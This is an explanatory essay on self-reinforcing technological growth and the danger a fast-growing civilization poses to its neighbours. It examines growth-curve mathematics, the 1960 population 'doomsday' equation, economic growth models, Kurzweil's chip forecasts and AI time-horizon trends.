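# Accelerating technological growth and the danger a fast-growing civilization poses to its neighbours

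## The argument and the growth curves it relies on

Technology is partly a product of earlier technology. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, and better instruments lead to discoveries that make still better instruments possible. Many writers have concluded that technological progress speeds itself up. Some warn that a civilization that looks weak today could therefore become able to destroy its neighbours before they notice the change or decide how to respond. Much the same reasoning appears in writing about extraterrestrial life, where the neighbours are civilizations around other stars, and in writing about war and artificial intelligence, where they are countries on Earth.

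The argument has four premises:

1. Technological growth reinforces itself, and goes on doing so for a long time.
2. The power to harm others grows along with technology.
3. A growing civilization crosses the harm threshold sooner than its neighbours can observe the growth and respond. The harm threshold is the level of capability at which a civilization can destroy a neighbour, however advanced that neighbour is.
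4. The neighbours can neither trust the growing civilization nor restrain it.

Together these give a neighbour a reason to hide or to attack early, since proof of hostile intent may come too late. The argument needs all four. A weak civilization stays weak if its growth stalls early, and wealth need not bring the power to destroy if defences improve as quickly as weapons. The growing party does not have to overtake its neighbour to be dangerous, though, just as a poor country with a few nuclear missiles can devastate a rich one.

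The claim about speed compares how long a civilization takes to grow with how long its neighbours take to respond. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) puts the time a potential adversary needs to grow at roughly 10,000 years, which is how long humans took to go from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes into interstellar space. The paper is mainly about civilizations moving so close to the speed of light that their own clocks run slow; travellers heading for Earth fast enough would see that whole history in less than a year. For civilizations that stay at home, the delay comes from distance. Light from a planet 100 light-years away shows it as it was a century ago, and anything sent in reply takes at least another century to arrive. An economy growing at 3% a year multiplies several hundredfold in those 200 years. Countries on Earth face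 no comparable delay, so the premise that growth can outpace a response has to rest on secrecy, slow decisions or very fast growth.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought restraint was hopeless. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else makes it first. He offered no historical case to support this claim about incentives.

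Four cases test whether growth lasts: world population, which a 1960 equation projected to reach infinity in November 2026; computer chips; AI research, where some expect an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems design better AI systems; and energy use, together with the absence of visible aliens. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which a weak civilization can suddenly leap past a strong one, depends on all four of the argument's premises. Preventive war against a rising power and game models of striking first test whether rivals can trust or restrain each other. The case of one country outgrowing the rest of the world tests whether a faster-growing country gains power over others before they can copy its growth. Sabotage of a rival's AI project tests whether rivals can both observe and restrain each other, because the saboteur must see the project in time and be able to stop it.

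### What "singularity" means

Discussions of accelerating technology often use the word "singularity", in several senses that are easy to confuse. The earliest well-known use appears in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and gives no mechanism or date.

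Vinge used "singularity" more narrowly, to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's singularity limits what people living before the event can know about what comes after it, and no quantity has to become large, let alone infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word by analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, and physics, where it is a place where the rules change profoundly.

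In the mathematics of growth curves, a finite-time singularity is the date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. The equation must stop describing reality before that date. Almost nobody expects growth to actually become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models does, and treats the singular date as a sign that some process missing from the model must take over first. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term and notes that few if any writers find the one about infinite progress plausible. It is therefore correct to object that nothing real becomes infinite, but the objection refutes very little.

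The senses can also conflict. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a person who extrapolates smooth technological trends past the arrival of superhuman AI cannot also hold that what follows is unpredictable. Smooth trends support the forecast that a neighbour will become powerful. Unpredictability supports a different part of the argument, that the neighbour is hard to trust because nobody can say what it will want once it has changed.

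### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let A stand for the level of technology, however measured. A standard model of self-reinforcing growth makes the speed of growth depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, k is a positive constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A grows, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

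When r is below 1, doubling the technology less than doubles the speed of progress. Starting from A₀, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r)),

which goes on rising forever at an ever smaller percentage rate. With r = 0 the growth is a straight line, and with r = ½ it is quadratic.

When r equals 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt). This is exponential growth. A increases at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time.

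When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with A and A becomes infinite at a finite time. The formula for r below 1 still applies, but 1−r is now negative, so the quantity in square brackets shrinks over time. A becomes infinite when that quantity reaches zero, at time A₀^(1−r)/((r−1)k).

None of these curves has a ceiling. The logistic equation adds one:

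dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)

While A is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches L, the bracket and the growth both fall towards zero. The result is a logistic curve, or S-curve, in which growth speeds up until A reaches half of L and then slows down. There is good reason to expect a ceiling on anything that uses up resources. Sandberg notes that even if a civilization expands at the speed of light, the volume of space it can reach grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. It is less obvious that knowledge has a limit or depends much on resources.

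Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by about 3% a year (k = 0.03). The logistic curve below has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | r = ½ | Exponential (r = 1) | Logistic | Hyperbola (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 20 | 17 | none |
| 200 | 16 | 403 | 80 | none |
| 300 | 30 | 8,103 | 99 | none |

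The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 33 because each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 10 takes 30 years, from 10 to 100 takes three years, and from 100 to 1,000 takes about four months. The infinitely many steps add up to 33⅓ years. On the exponential curve, every tenfold increase takes 77 years, so the total time grows without limit and the curve never reaches infinity. Ord applies this test, in the form of an integral, to any equation in which growth depends on the present level. It shows that some growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity, such as dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential.

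How far a civilization gets ahead of its neighbour depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two civilizations follow the same path, one of them three years behind. If growth is exponential, the leader is always about 9% ahead. If it is hyperbolic, the leader is 10% ahead at first, but its level is almost twice the other's by its 30th year and ten times the other's by its 33rd. If it is logistic, the one behind eventually catches up. Ord similarly argues that a feedback loop in AI research would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

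A civilization can endanger its neighbours even if its growth has a ceiling. If the harm threshold in the example were 50, the logistic civilization would cross it around year 153 and stay above it. Ord allows that even a hyperbola may describe a real process well across many orders of magnitude before it fails. The first premise therefore requires growth to last only until the civilization reaches the harm threshold.

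### What early data can show

After 30 years the exponential and logistic curves in the table differ by less than 2%, and few historical measures of technology are accurate enough to detect that. If the ceiling is 1,000 instead of 100, the difference is less than 0.2%. A mild hyperbola is nearly as hard to distinguish from the exponential. With r = 1.1, the curve is at 2.6 in year 30, though it reaches infinity in year 333. Thirty years of good data would rule out r = 2 but almost none of the other possibilities.

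More careful statistics do not remove the difficulty. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data carry plenty of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling, because the term containing the ceiling has had hardly any effect yet. They construct S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling. A forecaster would learn nothing about where growth on such a curve stops, even from an unlimited number of error-free measurements of the early stretch.

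Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to predict the turning point too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Forecasts of "peak oil" showed the same error. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak just ahead while production went on rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the bias behind such results, which is that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits.

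A similar dispute has arisen recently over AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that its turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either a logistic or an exponential curve. METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons, but they fitted the horizons themselves, so the few newest and longest ones dominated their result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the more general objection that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

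The next AI system released departed from the fitted curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. The Decoder reports that by March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the series up to its last point in May 2026 and still found exponential growth.

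That is a clear failure for one forecast of levelling off, but it is weaker evidence about the true shape of the curve, partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps on the chart. Some curves do flatten. The airspeed record, an example from Astral Codex Ten, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Someone who understood the engines could have foreseen that limit, but not from the list of records alone. Judging the first premise likewise requires knowing what drives growth and what might stop it.

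### The Fermi paradox and early attack

Other civilizations, if any exist, would provide further evidence about how long growth lasts. The Fermi paradox is the contrast between the many places where civilizations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) credits David Viewing with making the paradox explicit in 1975, and mentions that critics have objected to naming it after Fermi. The lack of any sign of other civilizations fits the idea that growth usually stops early, but it fits equally well with the idea that civilizations are rare or hide from one another out of fear.

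Fear could also lead a civilization to attack, either preemptively or preventively. A preemptive strike answers an imminent threat, such as an army massing at the border. A preventive strike is meant to stop a future threat from a party that may have neither the means nor the intention to attack today. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), whose title refers to the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, deals with the preventive case, in which one civilization destroys another before the other can endanger it. Unlike a preemptive attacker, who can point to preparations that are under way, a preventive attacker has only a forecast, and so depends on the kind of extrapolation that early data support so poorly. If a neighbour really can cross the harm threshold faster than anyone can observe it, there may be no period in which the threat is both visible and still avoidable. In that case preemption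 is impossible, and any attack would have to be based on a guess.

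## The 1960 equation that predicted infinite population on 13 November 2026

World population is the longest record of growth that speeds itself up. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. The growing civilization here is humanity as a whole, which has no neighbour, so the case bears only on the first premise, that growth reinforces itself and continues to do so for a long time.

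### Why a larger population might grow faster

Von Foerster and colleagues began with births and deaths. If N is the number of people, γ the births per person per year and θ the deaths per person per year, then

dN/dt = (γ − θ)N = aN

If the percentage growth rate, a, stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as the population, N, gets larger, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, produces the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

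People may differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. The paper put the point in terms of game theory. Animals that cannot coordinate play something close to a zero-sum game against one another, in which one animal's meal is another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. An extra person then makes the coalition more capable of dealing with hazards and improving living conditions. Von Foerster and colleagues offered the growth of cities and mass communication as signs of this, and therefore made the growth rate rise with population:

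a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Putting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

which is the equation for self-reinforcing growth from the previous section, with r = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the singular date and K is another constant.

Any positive k makes r greater than 1, so every version of this equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, warned in November 2026 that the way any forecasting model is built determines in advance which results it can give (Asharq Al-Awsat, *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم*, 2026). The population data could determine the date of the infinity, but they could have cast doubt on the infinity itself only by making k very large, which would have brought the curve close to an ordinary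 exponential.

### Fitting the curve

The data were 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster and colleagues had thrown out any that seemed merely to repeat another. They used least squares, which picks the constants that make the total of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible, and obtained:

- a singular date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
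- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Since k is almost exactly 1, the equation puts world population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026. A k near 1 also makes r about 2, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

The population doubles in (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, or about half the time remaining. With 100 years left, it doubles in about 50 years, and with 50 years left, in about 25.

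The choice of day was partly a joke. The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, but Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day is meaningless because the prediction has a margin of five and a half years, and even that margin holds only if the equation has the right form and the estimates are sound. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive version of the model, gives a reasonably good fit when population reaches infinity around 2100 and k = 1.17.

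Von Foerster and colleagues also extended the curve into the past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. They conceded that their assumption that people communicate with one another is meaningless that far back. They made no similar concession about the curve's future end, except to say that people could choose to depart from it. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate by about half.

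According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe the literal prediction and wanted to show that accelerating growth must lead to trouble, but he never said so in the journal. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his archived papers and found that he alone wrote the replies to critics that appeared under all three authors' names. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, reads the paper as making a conditional claim, which was correct: population would approach infinity if it went on growing as before, so it could not go on growing that way.

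### Thirty years of success

Demographers disliked the article. Letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was badly wrong about the timing. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

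| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Formula's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.4% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For three decades the actual population was larger than the "doomsday" formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science* during this period: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The formula gives 3.6 billion for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion people, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were 5 billion. The economist Javier Birchenall noted in an October 2026 essay for *Science*, summarised by Nautilus, that conventional projections did worse in the 1960s and 1970s because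 they were repeatedly too low.

World population began to lag behind the equation's prediction in the mid-1990s. SciTechDaily dates the change to about 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still above the prediction in 1994.

The equation's failure was visible in the growth rate thirty years before it was visible in the population total. The equation requires the percentage rate to rise every year, but the actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. The equation called for only 1.6% in 1963, so the population was ahead of the prediction, and it took three decades of slowing growth to lose that lead. Umpleby's title was accurate in 1987, although the growth rate had been falling for 24 years by then.

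World population reached 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The first doubling took 47 years. The second took 48, though the formula predicted it would take less than 27.

### What critics could have known in 1960

One early objection was that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is correct, and it rules out an infinite population. Each round of a feedback loop takes some time, called the generation time, and if that time cannot shrink below some minimum, infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite period. But nine months is a weak limit, because the formula's doubling time falls below it only in the spring of 2025, when there would already be about 120 billion people. The objection therefore leaves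 almost the whole forecast unchallenged.

A better objection is that falling death rates alone could not have produced the growth the formula required. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that the population grew mainly because sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease helped more children survive, not because people were having many more children. But death rates can fall only so far. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people in the world, so even if nobody had died, the population would have grown by only 3.5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 1999 onwards. Birth rates would have had to rise well above their 1960 level, and nothing in the data suggested that they would.

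So demographers in 1960 had good reason to expect the curve to fail within forty years, but little reason to expect it to outperform their own projections for thirty years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who has written on how many people the Earth can support, told Popular Science, more generously, that nobody at the time knew the fastest growth in human history would peak within a few years.

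### People produce ideas, and ideas feed people

The coalition argument explains loosely why population growth might accelerate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a more exact mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His model has three parts. First, output depends on technology A and population p, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Secondly, population adjusts to the food supply, as Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798. When income per person rises above a subsistence level ȳ, more children survive, and the population grows until income is back at ȳ. That fixes the population at

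p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people and leaves each of them as poor as before. Thirdly, everyone has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast in percentage terms:

dA/dt = g p A

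where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the three gives

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)] p²

Kremer's equation is von Foerster's with k equal to 1, and the 1960 fit had given k as 0.990. Kremer derived it from assumptions about farming and invention, while von Foerster and colleagues had found theirs by fitting a curve.

A model's fit to a curve is weak evidence when other explanations predict the same curve, so Kremer looked for a test that did not depend on dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have progressed furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them after 1500. The order matched this prediction. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had cities and farming, Australia had neither,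 Tasmania had even simpler tools than Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. However, five cases are very few, and a large landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating. The comparison supports a link between population and technology, but it cannot show that the link is as strong as the equation requires.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's second assumption has failed. As countries industrialise, they go through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow, usually decades later, with a surge of population in between. Once the transition is complete, richer people have fewer children. Ideas still raise output, but additional output no longer produces additional people to have ideas. Davidson (2021) describes this as a broken feedback loop in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

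In Kremer's equations, if population, p, stops growing, the growth rate of technology, gp, stops growing too, and hyperbolic growth becomes exponential. Davidson reports roughly this pattern in the leading economies, where income per person has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900. But the number of researchers kept rising through the twentieth century, which by Kremer's third equation should have kept technology accelerating, and it did not. New ideas seem to have become harder to find, as the record of computer chips shows in detail.

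Davidson dates the break in the leading economies to about 1880, yet world population growth kept accelerating until 1963, probably because medicine and sanitation developed in rich countries were by then saving children in poor ones. If so, the curve fitted the decades around 1960 partly by luck. The loop that may have produced the acceleration had already broken in the places where most new technology came from, but the spread of existing technology kept population close to the curve for a while longer.

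The United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, but that may be too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated in August 2026 that world fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant, according to *Человечество вымирает!* (2026) in the Russian magazine Sobaka.ru. They extrapolated their 2026 figure from data that end in 2023.

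### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

World output may be a better measure of a civilization's power than its population, and its long-run record also looks hyperbolic. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a power law, with random shocks around it, to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The central curve reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson, who worked with Roodman at the foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrates the acceleration behind this date with Roodman's data. Annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts growth of 30% a year only decades away. Davidson considers such growth this century plausible, though far from certain, chiefly because AI systems might do the work that a faster-growing population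 would have done.

Roodman's fit, like von Foerster's, has growth speeding up, but the newest and most reliable data show it slowing. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% in recent decades. The ancient data are also less independent of the population record than they appear. Nobody measured output before modern times, so economists mostly multiply an estimated population by an income not far above subsistence, and the result accelerates because the population does.

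The population estimates are poor as well. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ. Later estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million, which would make growth over the next seventeen centuries much slower and the eventual acceleration more sudden. In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that figures from before about 1500 are too close to guesswork to establish smooth acceleration. He also argued that a sudden change at the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well.

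The economist Robin Hanson had already built a model of that kind in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which described two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Growth in each period was around a hundred times faster than in the one before, and on a chart that covers all of history, three such exponentials in sequence are easy to mistake for a hyperbola.

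Two other findings favour jumps, though neither is decisive. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. If growth had followed a single smooth curve, an early forecast should not have been a thousand years too early. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a statistical test to date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, after which a "growth spiral" set in, but the method assumes that humanity first had to pass exactly six improbable steps. Davidson's figure of 0.3% around 1400 counts against jumps, because it would mean that growth had sped up well before there were factories. However, much of the world was then recovering from the Black Death, and a population refilling empty farmland grows quickly without new technology.

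The evidence is too thin to settle the dispute, but the two views imply different amounts of warning for a watching neighbour. The growth rate of a civilization on a hyperbola climbs for centuries before the steep part, whereas a civilization that grows by jumps may look stagnant for thousands of years and then change within a few generations, and no study of its past growth would show when. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested another jump within a century or so, though it rests on only two recorded jumps.

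### How much the two thousand years were worth

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast fairly safe because it reached only 4% beyond the period they had data for. That was true in years, but the forecast covered more population growth than all of recorded history. Their curve doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then five more times by October 2024, and infinitely often in the two years after that. Long experience of a population that grew by a fraction of a percent a year gave very little evidence about whether one could grow by 10%. The growth rate is therefore a better guide than the number of years to how far a hyperbolic forecast has gone beyond past experience.

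Treating such a forecast as certain did harm. The paper was one of many contributions to the fear of overpopulation that motivated India's forced sterilisations in the mid-1970s and China's one-child policy. Pielke considers the human suffering from both policies enormous, and Spears believes birth rates would probably have fallen without them. The governments were responding to a real trend, but it had already reversed by the time they acted.

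The curve's failure weakens the first premise less than it may seem to. The premise needs growth to continue until a civilization can destroy its neighbours, and countries on Earth reached that point before population growth slowed. Human population growth kept accelerating until 1963, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs and put satellites into orbit.

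## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the rising research cost of faster chips

World population stopped accelerating once richer people began to have fewer children, but technology might still accelerate by another route. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that engineers use today's machines to design better ones, which then speed up the next round of design. Computer chips are the best test of this idea because engineers have recorded their progress for more than fifty years. Chips also affect how dangerous one country can become to another, since countries use them to guide missiles, break codes and train AI systems.

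### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving quickly until its method runs out of potential. Engineers then switch to a new method and growth resumes. By his count, computing had gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines, he found it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He believed the pace of technical progress as a whole was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

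Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* applied the law to everything since the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the book describes a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, leading to a Singularity in the mid-2040s in which human and artificial intelligence merge. They also identify the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

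Kurzweil's mathematical model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Knowledge improves computers, and computers help engineers add to their knowledge:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. To explain why the doubling time had shrunk, Kurzweil added N, the amount people spend on computers, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, at a rate n:

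dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of computing power is now c₁c₂N, so it rises in step with spending. If V₀ is the starting level and g the starting growth rate, the solution is

V(t) = V₀ exp[(g/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This is an exponential of an exponential, which has no finite-time singularity, and Kurzweil says plainly that growth will only look infinite to people living through it. The solution he printed contains a slip. It has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), so its percentage growth rate rises only in a straight line. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data does have the right form:

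calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Under this formula, the doubling time of computing power per dollar falls from 3.6 years in 1910 to 14 months in 2001 and 10.5 months in 2026.

Exponential growth is easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects to Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements amount to 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, that the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, the one after that seven, "and so on". The 14 and seven years fit either kind of growth. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But if the pace doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12½, 6½ and 4½ years, and they then shrink more and more slowly, so their total has no limit.

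### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil deserves credit for attaching dates to his forecasts. The table lists the main ones whose dates have passed. All come from the 2001 essay, and the one about glasses also appears in *Accelerating Intelligence*. He estimated the computing power of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second per connection.

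| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second | 2005 | It reached just over a quarter of that; another IBM machine got there in 2008 |
| Computers disappear into glasses and contact lenses that write images onto the retina | About 2009 | Did not happen |
| A supercomputer matches one human brain | 2010 | Happened in about 2012 |
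| Computers read and understand documents on their own | 2010s | Language models did this fairly well by about 2020 |
| Moore's law ends | 2019 at the latest | It slowed, but transistor counts were still rising in 2026 |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | About 2023 | $1,000 bought a thirtieth of it at most |

The last of these is the most direct test of the law, because it concerns the quantity V in the equations. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,700 in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest consumer graphics card, sold for slightly less than that. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary precision, or 7 × 10¹⁴ with the less precise 8-bit numbers that AI systems can use. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of between 30 and 240, and the gap is growing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview*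 (2009), he said that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years. That would require a millionfold rise by 2026, but at the rate graphics processors have improved, the rise has been closer to a hundredfold.

The dates of Kurzweil's best-known forecasts have not yet arrived. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 forecast looks far less outlandish now than it did in 2001, but AI has advanced by a different route from the one he described, with companies buying enormous numbers of chips. In his model's terms, N grew much faster than he expected and V much more slowly.

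### Milestones that point to the 2020s

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also tried to show acceleration on a far longer scale. He plotted the gaps between 27 milestones listed by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. The physicist Alexander Panov, working separately in Moscow, compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

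Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, so that a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of one-fiftieth of a milestone per year. For the list Kurzweil used, the best-fitting curve was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singular date of 2027. Each curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Both are hyperbolas, so Kurzweil was wrong to call the pattern exponential. The curves also closely resemble von Foerster's equation for population, in date as well as shape. Korotayev thinks the agreement shows that a real regularity governs billions of years of evolution, especially as Modis and Panov did not share a single source. He does not expect infinite progress, however. He reads the late 2020s as a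 probable turning point, after which change will gradually slow.

The fit is much less impressive than it looks. Suppose each milestone on a list is half as old as the one before. A milestone of age T is then followed by another after T/2 years, so the rate is 2/T. This is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, including the numerator of 2, with the singularity on the day the author compiled the list. Modis's milestones come close to this pattern, with the gap after each one always between a third and nine-tenths of its age. On a chart covering more than eight powers of ten, points that deviate this little seem to lie exactly on a line.

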